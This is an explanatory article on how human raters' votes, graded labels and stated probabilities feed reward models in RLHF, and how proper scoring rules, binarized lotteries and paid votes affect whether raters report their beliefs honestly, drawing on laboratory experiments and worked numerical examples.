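# Asking raters for a vote or a probability: honest reporting in human preference data

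## Comparisons, ratings and the beliefs behind them

Human preference data record people's judgments of AI output, most often which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use the data to train large language models, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model learns from these judgments to score responses, and its scores guide further training of the language model. The people who judge are called raters, annotators or labelers, among other names. Some are paid, and others are ordinary chatbot users.

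A separate body of theory, from statistics and economics, deals with how to get honest judgments from people who have interests of their own. Its best-known device is the proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which an expert does best by stating the probability she actually believes. The rule requires a stated probability and a later outcome to score it against. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain meets both conditions, since the next day it either rains or stays dry. A rater who clicks "A is better" gives no probability, and usually nothing happens afterwards that could show whether she was right.

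### From a comparison to a reward

In the simplest task, a rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and submits a vote, a binary report of which response is better. Interfaces vary a good deal, and Lambert gives examples in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF. ChatGPT has shown two answers side by side and asked the user to choose. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by visitors' comparisons, added a button for ties. A demo from the research institute Ai2 asks only for a thumbs up or down on a response, and image generators let the user pick one picture from several.

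In other tasks, raters report how much better one response is than the other. Their answer is a graded label, chosen from a short ordered scale known as a Likert scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they have stored about a user, participants chose among "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", and the two matching options for B. Anthropic's early research on Claude used an eight-point scale with no tie, so every rater had to lean one way. Raters for HelpSteer2, an open dataset from Nvidia, scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and the preference comes from the difference between the scores.

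Much of this detail is lost before training. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the labels to pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades ("significantly better", "better", "slightly better", "marginally better"), then merged the top two and discarded every comparison with one of the lower two.

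The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. To fit it to votes, developers need an assumption that connects rewards to choices, and most of them take it from a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry. In the form that Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

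P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.50. If A's reward exceeds B's by 0.405, then e^(−0.405) is about 0.667, and the probability is 1/1.667, or 0.60. A lead of 2.2 gives 0.90. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it.

Training uses the formula to fit scores to votes. For each comparison, the reward model scores both responses, the formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability for the response that the rater chose, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, the total loss is smallest when the predicted probability of A matches the observed share of 0.6, which puts the gap at ln(60/40) = 0.405. At that gap, each vote for A adds 0.51 to the loss and each vote for B adds 0.92. Most real pairs get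 only one vote or a few, so the model has to pool what it learns across similar prompts.

The fitted 0.60 could mean that 60% of raters always prefer A, or that every rater chooses A six times in ten. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, which usually includes the rater's identity. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes another ambiguity. If some prompts produce noisier judgments than others, the choice probability depends on the reward gap divided by the noise, and votes determine only that ratio. A gap of 0.405 with noise of 1 and a gap of 4.05 with noise of 10 both give 0.60.

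### What "70% for A" can mean

Asking the rater for a number still leaves her answer ambiguous, because "70% for A" could mean at least three different things.

A rater who reports 70% for A could mean how much she likes A. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes an interface built on this reading, in which the user moves a slider between −1 and 1 and its distance from the middle represents the size of the reward difference. On this reading, a rater at 70% is less enthusiastic about A than a rater at 95%, but no less certain.

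A rater who marks response A "slightly better" could mean how sure she is of a fact. Suppose two responses give different dates for a treaty, and she half remembers the date in A and puts her chance of being right at 70%. If A does have the right date, it is far better, not slightly better. Or she could mean what share of other people would choose A. Liu and colleagues propose writing this second reading into the instructions, by telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would think the response better. This would give the label a numerical meaning that a reward model can use directly. It would also be hard for raters, since, as they acknowledge, no individual rater has access to the population's preference. The proposal assumes that the labels will be right on average across raters, as when 787 people at an English fair guessed the weight of an ox and their mean was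 off by a pound.

Lambert's lecture includes two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one in rhyme and one in loose verse, which show how much the possible meanings of a rating can differ. A rater may like the loose one very much and still expect only 30% of readers to agree with her, and there is no fact for her to be sure or unsure about. With the treaty dates, she may care little which response wins and be nearly certain which date is correct.

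The wording of a question strongly affects how to interpret a rater's answer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for a rater, who can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, give evidence, or exercise a kind of authority as a representative of the public. "Which best fits company policy?" suits the first role. "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" asks for evidence about a fact, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence about other people. In Coyne's view, a bare "which do you prefer?" may invite the rater to decide rather than to give any evidence.

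A scoring rule can reward honest reports only if it has something observable to score them against. A confidence report is a number between 0 and 1 for how probable the rater thinks a specified event is. It is scored against a reference event, an observable fact such as a treaty's date in an archive or another rater's vote. Raters can report their certainty about a fact or their estimate of other people's choices in this form. They cannot directly report how much they like something this way, because no later observation shows that a person liked a poem 70% rather than 80%.

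### Why a rater might misreport

Judging a pair carefully takes more time than clicking at random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models this problem with a commitment level, which the rater chooses and the company cannot see. The commitment level is the probability that she judges the pair properly; otherwise she flips a coin. If careful raters choose A 90% of the time and the commitment level is one half, the observed rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70, and the fitted reward gap drops from 2.20 to 0.85. The company cannot tell from the 70% alone whether raters were careless or really disagreed. In image labelling, a company can catch a careless worker because each picture has a correct label, but most text comparisons have no correct answer, so disagreement alone does not show that a rater was careless.

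Companies therefore check raters and tie money or influence to the results, which gives raters a new motive. Liu, Cai and colleagues study a contract with a base salary and a bonus for raters who pass a test on "golden questions", comparisons that look like the others but have a highly certain answer. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor's quality control included removing annotations from people who consistently had low agreement with others. For its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five raters judged each sample, and the overall preference was the rounded average of the three scores that agreed most. These are sensible ways to reduce noise, but a rater with a sincere, unusual opinion risks losing influence, and if she understands the rule she has reason to report what she expects the others to report. Raters disagree often enough for this to matter. *Diverging Preferences*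 (2024) measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and found 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for a second dataset, MultiPref.

A rater may also have a stake in how the model turns out, apart from any payment for the report. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to many people's pooled votes ranks responses by Borda count, or how often each response beats the alternatives on average. Voting theorists have long known that people can manipulate this rule. In the paper's hypothetical, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off customers to say less about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A student who needs that information could vote for it honestly, but she could also vote against every popular rival, including answers she thinks are good, to lower their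 averages. The strength of this motive depends on the rater. A contractor working through hundreds of strangers' prompts probably has little stake. Users have more, and *Users as Annotators* (2025), which examines ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons, notes that data from users comes without quality control.

Some bad labels involve no misreporting. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue from sixty years of survey research that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The study of chatbot memory offers a direct check. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured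 the same response in 68.0% of them. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" judgments, which had been more consistent. Ten people is a small sample, but the result illustrates a limit of payment. A well-designed reward can give raters a reason to think harder and state what they believe, but it cannot elicit a belief from someone who has none.

### Three raters and one pair of responses

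Suppose an expert panel will judge the two responses next week, and the reference event is that the panel finds A better. Three raters read the pair today. One knows the subject and puts the probability of this event at 0.90. The other two lean slightly toward B and put it at 0.45 each.

| Rater | Probability that the panel prefers A | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | A |
| 2 | 0.45 | B |
| 3 | 0.45 | B |
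| Combined | mean 0.60 | B, by two to one |

The mean of the probabilities favours A, but the votes favour B, even though both columns honestly report the same raters' beliefs. The votes don't record that one rater was nearly sure while two were close to indifferent. A Bradley–Terry model would put A ahead by 0.405 if fitted to the mean, and B ahead by 0.693 if fitted to the votes.

This doesn't prove that A is better. The mean weights all three raters equally, and if the first is overconfident, the two cautious ones may be right. The median of the three probabilities is 0.45, which agrees with the votes. Votes are also the right kind of data if the developer wants to know what share of the public would choose A, and three people drawn at random each vote for the response they like, although three votes are too few to estimate that share well. Votes lose information when they stand in for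 beliefs about something outside the raters, as they do with the panel.

A dishonest rater can also influence the result more with a probability than with a vote. Suppose the second rater wants B to win. She already votes for B, so lying can't make her vote help B any more. If she reports a probability, she can say 0.10 instead of 0.45, which lowers the mean to 0.48 and makes B win. A developer who collects richer reports without giving raters a reason to be truthful may therefore get worse data than votes would provide. What should raters report, and what should the developer score it against, so that honesty is their best strategy?

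## How a scoring rule rewards an honest probability

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier published a formula for grading forecasts that give a probability of rain instead of a yes or no. The formula works just as well for grading a rater who gives a probability that next week's expert panel will prefer response A.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Statisticians often write the number as a loss, so that lower is better, and a company can turn the loss into money by paying a fixed sum minus some multiple of it. Brier's formula, which economists call the quadratic scoring rule, squares the distance between the report and the outcome. If the rater reports q, her loss is (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it doesn't. A report of 0.6 for A gives her a loss of 0.16 if the panel prefers A and 0.36 if it prefers B.

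A rule is proper if, for every p, a rater who believes the probability is p cannot lower her expected loss by reporting anything else. It is strictly proper if every other report raises her expected loss. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) uses the weaker condition as its definition. That condition is easy to meet. A company that pays $5 for any number uses a proper rule, because the rater earns the same whether she reports honestly or at random. Some natural formulas are not even proper. If the loss is the distance between report and outcome, a rater who believes 0.49 does best to report 0, according to *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017).

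### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

To see why the quadratic rule is strictly proper, take a rater who believes the event has probability p and reports q. She expects the loss (1 − q)² with probability p and the loss q² with probability 1 − p:

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out the brackets gives p − 2pq + q², because the two terms in pq² cancel. Adding and subtracting p² then splits the result into two parts:

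expected loss = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The rater's report q affects only the squared term, (q − p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If her probability for A is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reporting 1, the closest equivalent to a vote for A, raises it to 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40.

The term without q, p(1 − p), reflects how uncertain she is. It peaks at 0.25 when she believes 0.5 and falls to zero when she is certain. No report can reduce this part of her expected penalty. Because the calculation uses her own belief, reporting what she thinks is best by her own estimate, even if she is badly wrong about the panel.

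The logarithmic rule sets the loss at −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected loss, −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), falls as q rises to p and increases after that, so the honest report is again the only best one. For a rater who believes the probability is 0.6, the two rules compare as follows.

| Report | Expected quadratic loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
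|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.696 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.778 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.984 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | infinite |

The loss is infinite because a rater who reports 1 has ruled out an outcome she thinks has a 40% chance. A company that pays by the logarithmic rule has to keep reports away from 0 and 1, for instance by accepting only numbers between 0.01 and 0.99.

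Developers already use the logarithmic rule to train reward models. The Bradley–Terry loss is this rule, with the reward model as the forecaster and the rater's vote as the reference event. Because the rule is strictly proper, the fitted probability settles at 0.6 when 60 of 100 raters choose A.

### The curve behind every proper rule

These two rules belong to a large family, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971). Gneiting and Raftery gave a general treatment in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007). Apart from some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule comes from a convex (bowl-shaped) function, and every convex function yields a proper scoring rule.

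The reason can be seen on a graph with the rater's belief, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and her expected score on the vertical axis. The score is the loss with a minus sign, so higher is better. Each report determines her score if the event happens and her score if it doesn't. The line for that report runs straight from the "doesn't happen" score at belief 0 to the "happens" score at belief 1. Its height at a belief of 0.6 is the expected score of someone who believes 0.6 and makes that report. The rater wants the report whose line is highest at her own belief.

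A proper scoring rule can be built from a bowl-shaped curve by letting the line that shows each report's expected score be the one that just touches the curve at that report. A straight line that touches a bowl from underneath stays below it everywhere else. At a belief of 0.6, the line for the report 0.6 reaches the curve, while the lines for 0.5 and 0.9 pass beneath it. Honesty therefore gives the highest expected score, and the gap between the curve and a line is the expected score lost by that misreport. Conversely, every proper rule produces such a curve, because the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always bowl-shaped, and propriety means that each line touches this edge at its own belief.

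For the quadratic rule, the curve is p² − p. It starts at 0, falls to −0.25 at a belief of one half and rises back to 0. The line that touches it at 0.6 meets the left edge at −0.36 and the right edge at −0.16, which are the two losses from the panel example with their signs reversed. If a curve has a straight stretch, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Everyone whose belief falls within that stretch has the same best line, so the company can't distinguish their beliefs.

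The curve also determines what a rater gains by learning more before she answers. Suppose she believes 0.6, and checking a reference would move her to either 0.9 or 0.1. To be consistent, she must expect to reach 0.9 with probability 0.625, since 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. Under the quadratic rule, her expected loss drops from 0.24 to 0.09 either way, a saving of 0.15. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study this incentive with an expert who predicts a biased coin and can first flip it as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per flip. All proper rules reward her for stating her true estimate, but they differ in how much they reward a precise one. The difference matters because a company usually wants careful judgment from its raters at least as much as candour.

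### How little a small misreport costs

The quadratic rule squares the error, so an error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected loss, and an error of 0.05 adds 0.0025. If the company pays $8 × (1 − loss), a rater who believes 0.6 and reports 0.7 earns 8 cents less on average. If it pays 50 cents × (1 − loss) for each comparison, she earns half a cent less. Checking the reference in the example above is worth fifteen times as much as correcting this 0.1 error.

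Under any smooth scoring rule, a small misreport adds little to a rater's expected loss, because a curve is level at its lowest point. Under the logarithmic rule, a misreport of the same size adds more near the ends of the scale. A rater who believes 0.9 and reports 0.8 adds 0.037 to her expected loss, against 0.020 for one who believes 0.6 and reports 0.5. Larger payments raise the cost of every misreport and the company's bill in the same proportion. Large lies add much more to the expected loss than small ones. Under the quadratic rule, the rater in the previous section who wanted B to win, and reported 0.10 when she believed 0.45, would add 0.35², or about 0.12. At $8, that comes to 98 cents.

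A rater won't learn much about small errors from experience either. If she correctly believes the probability is 0.6 but reports 0.7, she scores better than she would have by being honest 60% of the time, whenever the event happens. Her loss is 0.07 lower in those cases and 0.13 higher in the others. Her average loss is higher by the familiar 0.01, but the difference varies so much between events that it would take about 400 of them for the average to be two standard errors above zero. A developer trying to detect slightly dishonest raters from their scores has the same difficulty.

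### What the guarantee takes for granted

Someone must observe the event, because the company can't compute a loss if the panel never meets. The rater's report must also not influence the event. If the panel sees her 0.6 before it decides, her report helps produce the outcome that determines her pay.

The rater must have a probability in mind, which survey evidence from Ghafouri and colleagues makes doubtful for some questions. She must also want only the highest expected score. The guarantee fails if she has a stake in the event or in what the company does with her report. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give the example of weather forecasters who report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because their audience dislikes getting wet without warning. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2009) cite Karni and Safra's 1995 proof that no scoring rule recovers the probability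 from a person with a stake unless the designer knows her utility function completely.

Paying for a probability can also change people's other decisions. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025) studies this problem in experiments where people both act and state beliefs. It cites a repeated game in which Rutström and Wilcox compared paid and unpaid questions about beliefs and found that the payments changed how people played. A rater could do something similar if she earned money both for a vote that matched the panel's and for a good probability. She might vote for A and then shade her probability towards B, so that the second payment would help make up for losing the first. Experimenters often try to prevent this hedging by paying for one task picked at random, but that isn't always enough.

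### Paying in chances of a prize

A person who maximises expected money gives equal weight to a dollar gained and a dollar lost. Many people are risk-averse, meaning they would give up some money on average to avoid a bad result. The quadratic rule is not proper for them.

Suppose the company pays $8 × (1 − loss), and the rater believes the event has a probability of 0.8. Reporting 0.8 pays $7.68 if the event happens and $2.88 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.7 pays $7.28 or $4.08. The honest report pays 8 cents more on average, but reporting 0.7 reduces her risk. If her satisfaction rises with the square root of the money, she does better by reporting 0.7. Risk aversion thus pulls reports towards 0.5, and a developer who sees 0.7 can't tell whether the rater believes it or is being cautious.

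The remedy is to pay the rater with a chance to win a fixed prize. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* traces the idea to Smith in 1961, and Hossain and Okui developed it into a general method they called the binarized scoring rule. After the rater reports q and the outcome is known, a computer draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1. She wins the prize if her quadratic loss is smaller than that number, so her chance of winning is 1 minus the loss. For example, a loss of 0.04 gives her a 96% chance.

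There are now only two results, winning the prize or not. Write u(win) and u(lose) for what they are worth to her. Her expected utility is

u(lose) + [u(win) − u(lose)] × (chance of winning)

Her report affects only her chance of winning. As long as she prefers the prize to no prize, she does best to report p, because that minimises her expected loss and so maximises her chance of winning. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, since it concerns how she compares different amounts of money and only one amount is on offer. The following table shows the chances of winning for a rater who believes the probability is 0.8.

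| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance, at belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The proof covers anyone who prefers a larger chance of the prize to a smaller one, not only people who maximise expected utility. It even covers people who overweight small probabilities, as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes, provided that they don't regard losing as a gain. A company that wants the proof to cover these people should therefore pay no consolation prize.

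Hossain and Okui compared the binarized rule with the quadratic rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw how many of an urn's 100 balls were red, blue and black, and reported the probability of drawing a particular colour or colours. After ten practice rounds, every student answered one paid question under each rule. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 13 percentage points under the quadratic rule and 10 under the binarized rule. When the true probability rose by 10 points, reports rose by 8.4 points under the quadratic rule and 9.2 under the binarized rule. As the theory predicts, students who had been more risk-averse in an earlier task reported numbers closer to 50% under the quadratic rule, but not under the binarized rule.

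Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink found in 1999 that lottery prizes produced worse decisions than money did. Hossain and Okui's result suggests the opposite, at least for stating probabilities, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, obtained it again when each participant faced only one of the two rules. The two later studies compared one payment rule with another, so neither shows that either rule leads people to report truthfully. Even under the binarized rule, the Hokkaido students' answers leaned towards the middle.

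### What people report when they see the payments

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a red urn and a blue urn, along with the probability that a random draw had selected the red one, for example 3 in 10. They moved a slider to report how likely it was that the selected urn was red. To make an honest first report, they only had to repeat the number on the screen. They then saw a ball from the selected urn and reported again, and did the same after a second ball. The prize was $8.

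The researchers told every participant that an accurate report would give her the best chance of winning, but varied what else participants learned about the payments. Each group had about 60 people. In the table, a false report is any that differed from the number on the screen. The last column gives the share of all reports that moved from the true probability towards 50%.

| What participants learned | False reports, all questions | False reports, truth not 50% | Moved towards 50%, truth not 50% |
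|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy pays, plus the exact chances for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Accuracy pays, plus a description of the procedure in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy pays, and nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Seeing the incentives made people less honest. In the group that saw the exact chances, false reports were off by 17 points on average, too far to be slips of the slider. Only 15% of that group repeated the right number in all ten rounds, compared with half of those who were told only that accuracy pays. Another group started with no numbers and learned their chances of winning from feedback after each round. Their share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

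The table of winning chances shows why reports closer to 50% attracted participants. A participant who knows the probability is 0.8 and reports 0.7 lowers her chance of winning by 5 points if the likely urn turns up and raises it by 15 points if the unlikely one does. On average she loses one percentage point, worth 8 cents. Several participants explained in a questionnaire that they saw a report of 50% as safe because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Danz and colleagues measured attitudes to risk separately and found that they didn't predict who misreported. The lottery removed risk aversion as a motive for caution, as intended, but some participants were still drawn to a chance of winning that didn't depend on the urn.

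The calculator helps separate the causes of false reports. When the true probability was not 50%, Danz and colleagues attribute about 38% of the false reports in the full-information group to the task itself, such as confusion about the question. They attribute about 25% to failing to combine the two chances into one, which the calculator does for the participant. The other 37% remained even with the calculator. These shares are rough because they come from comparing groups, but they suggest that better explanations would solve only part of the problem.

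In the later guesses, participants had to combine the stated probability with the colours of the balls. This is closer to the work of a rater judging two essays, who has no answer on her screen to copy. Where the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of guesses in the full-information group were exactly 50%, against 2.9% in the group that saw no numbers. The effect on how far guesses were from the correct answer was smaller than for the simple question, partly because people are bad at this calculation however they are paid.

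To check whether the wording of the question was to blame, the researchers replaced the question with a choice of eleven pairs of lottery tickets. The tickets had the same chances as in the table, and the 162 new participants were told how likely each ticket in the pair was to count. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the probability was 20%, half picked a pair corresponding to a report closer to 50%.

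### What distorted probabilities do to the results

Reports that lean towards 50% can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund on why men choose to compete more often than women. Participants added numbers, chose whether to compete and reported how likely they thought they were to rank first in a group of four. Among those who did not see the payment numbers, men were about 15 percentage points more confident than women with the same performance, and this difference explained part of the gap in choosing to compete, as in the original study. Among those who did see them, the confidence gap was only 4 points and not statistically significant. More confident participants were still more likely to compete, but confidence no longer helped to explain why men competed more often than women. The replication was small, with 142 participants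 in the analysis.

The same distortion would weaken preference data where a confidence report should help most. In the previous section, one expert rater believed 0.90 and two others believed 0.45. Danz and colleagues estimate that, when the truth was 20% or 80%, reports moved on average about 29% of the way towards the middle. If the expert's report moved by the same proportion, she would report 0.78. With the other two unchanged, the mean would fall from 0.60 to 0.56, still in favour of A, and the fitted Bradley–Terry gap would fall from 0.405 to 0.25. The distortion also grew with distance from 50% in the experiment, so it would affect the most confident raters most.

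### Later studies, and the case for simpler questions

Other ways of eliciting beliefs have the same problem as the binarized rule. When Danz and colleagues ran the same comparison for the quadratic rule, with 60 people in each group, 39.2% of reports were false when participants saw the numbers and 25.6% when they didn't, again counting only questions where the truth was not 50%. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, tested a method that compares the report with a random threshold and found that false reports increased when participants learned the incentives. They spent just as long on the task, and Sun attributes the increase to misunderstanding. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed the experimental tests and concluded that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

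Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. This makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but a reanalysis cannot show that other people would behave as the Pittsburgh students did. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new run of the experiment to test whether the bias appears in broader settings and to examine other possible explanations, and collected the data in October 2025.

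Online work is closer than laboratory work to the conditions in which raters do their jobs. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on a research blog, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and a random-threshold method with asking people for their belief without paying for accuracy. The methods with theoretical guarantees did not always produce better data. Several earlier laboratory studies had found that paid questions produced better data than unpaid ones, and that rules with the guarantee did better than rules without it. The results may conflict partly because of what participants saw. A payment can make people take a question seriously, while a table of the chances of being paid can tempt them to hedge.

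One response is to tell raters that honest reporting is in their financial interest and leave out the numbers. Danz and colleagues got their most accurate reports this way, though they find it awkward to rely on incentives that work best when nobody can see them. Economists have called this the intimidation method, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2011 experiment on how accurately laypeople judged the quality of content, in which the method outperformed a proper scoring rule. The statement has to be true, and whether it is depends on how raters are paid. If a panel's verdict is the reference event and the rater has no stake in the result, a company can honestly say that an accurate probability gives her the best chance of the prize. If payment depends on other raters' reports, the claim may hold only if those raters are honest too, so a company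 that makes it without qualification risks deceiving raters.

Danz and colleagues lean towards asking for less instead. They doubt that people hold exact probabilities, and suggest questions with fewer possible answers and a sharper difference in pay between right and wrong. A researcher who needs to know only whether someone thinks an event is more than 30% likely can ask just that. In the original experiment on competition, participants guessed their rank and won $1 if they were right. The question was easy to explain and left no room for hedging, and it led to the same conclusions as the probabilities from participants who saw no payment numbers. For an event with two outcomes, such as a panel preferring A or B, the equivalent is to ask which outcome is more likely and pay for a correct guess, which is very nearly a vote.

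## What a vote or a graded label can reveal

Suppose a company pays a rater $1 if her vote matches an expert panel's later verdict, and nothing if it doesn't. She believes the panel will prefer A with probability p. Voting for A earns her p dollars on average and voting for B earns 1 − p, so she does best to vote for A whenever p is above one half. Raters with p = 0.51 and p = 0.99 cast the same vote, so the company can't tell them apart.

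A rater who votes against her own belief loses |2p − 1| dollars on average. That is 98 cents at a belief of 0.99, 20 cents at 0.60 and 2 cents at 0.51. When her belief is near one half, the payment hardly matters, so other motives can decide the vote. A rater with a belief of 0.55 who would like B to win gives up only 10 cents by voting for B.

Property elicitation is the study of what payments can get people to reveal about their beliefs. A property is some feature of a belief, such as the most likely outcome or the probability of one outcome. In *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017) say that a payment elicits a property if, for every possible belief, the answers with the highest expected payment are exactly the correct values of that property. In their weather example, paying a forecaster 1 for correctly predicting whether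 tomorrow will bring sun, rain or snow elicits only the outcome she thinks most likely. A paid vote works the same way, with two outcomes instead of three.

Replacing the vote with a slider doesn't help if the loss is the absolute difference between report and outcome, because that loss pushes reports to 0 or 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers connect this to an older result that such a loss elicits the median of a belief. The median is 0 or 1 when the outcome can only be 0 or 1.

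A paid vote also gives a rater little reason to learn more once she leans clearly to one side. Suppose she gives A a probability of 0.80, and checking a reference would be equally likely to raise that to 0.95 or lower it to 0.65. She would vote for A in both cases, so she expects 80 cents either way. If the company instead paid $1 × (1 − quadratic loss) for a stated probability, checking would add about 2 cents to her expected pay.

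### Moving the cut-off

The cut-off sits at one half only because both correct votes pay the same. If a correct vote for A pays a and a correct vote for B pays b, she prefers A when ap is greater than b(1 − p), which means

p > b / (a + b)

If a rater earns $1 for a correct vote for A and $3 for a correct vote for B, she votes for A only when she thinks it has more than a 75% chance of being correct. A researcher who wants to know whether the panel has more than a 30% chance of preferring A can pay 70 cents for a correct A and 30 cents for a correct B. A company can also move the cut-off by accident, for instance by paying a larger bonus for catching a bad response than for confirming a good one.

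The most useful cut-off is not always one half. In *Eliciting Categorical Data for Optimal Aggregation*, Ho, Frongillo and Chen (2016) modelled workers who share a starting belief and then see independent clues. They proved that the best cut-off for one worker is one half. For many workers who had each seen the same number of clues, they searched numerically and found that the best cut-off was the starting belief.

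For example, suppose everyone knows that A comes from a weaker model, and that the panel prefers such responses 20% of the time. Each rater's reading of the pair points to the right answer 70% of the time. A rater whose reading favours A raises their estimate that the panel prefers A from 20% to about 37%, and one whose reading favours B lowers it to about 10%. If raters vote for A only when their estimate is above 50%, they all vote for B, and the company would learn nothing from a thousand votes. Paying 80 cents for a correct vote for A and 20 cents for a correct vote for B lowers the cut-off to 20%, so each rater votes for the response their own reading favours. The company then has to combine the votes with the starting 20% instead of counting them, because two votes to one for A would still leave only a 37% chance that the panel prefers A.

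Ho and colleagues tested their two-option design on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that it predicted correct answers better than a more conventional interface.

A "can't tell" button adds a second cut-off. For example, a correct vote might pay $1, a wrong vote nothing, and the button 70 cents whatever the panel decides. A rater who wants the most money on average then votes for A if they think the probability that the panel will choose A is above 0.70, votes for B if it is below 0.30, and presses the button in between. If the button paid less than 50 cents, that rater would never press it.

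### A five-level scale

A graded label works the same way with more cut-offs. With the payments below, raters would do best by answering honestly on a five-level scale with cut-offs at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Label | Belief that the panel prefers A | Pay if it prefers A | Pay if it prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | below 0.2 | $0 | $2.00 |
| B slightly better | 0.2 to 0.4 | $0.80 | $1.80 |
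| About the same | 0.4 to 0.6 | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| A slightly better | 0.6 to 0.8 | $1.80 | $0.80 |
| A much better | above 0.8 | $2.00 | $0 |

Each step up the scale is a bet that the panel will prefer A. Moving from "A slightly better" to "A much better" gains the rater 20 cents if the panel prefers A and loses her 80 cents if it prefers B. The bet breaks even at a probability of 0.8, so she should take it only if she thinks the panel is more likely than that to prefer A. A rater who puts the probability at 0.7 expects to earn $1.50 from "A slightly better" and $1.40 from either neighbouring label.

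*Coarse Preference Elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2019) reaches a related conclusion for questions about a person's preferences. In a standard model of choice under uncertainty, a payment can make honest answers to a coarse question strictly best only if the question is equivalent to having the person choose from each of several menus and paying out one of those choices at random. The five-level scale is likewise equivalent to four choices, each for or against a bet.

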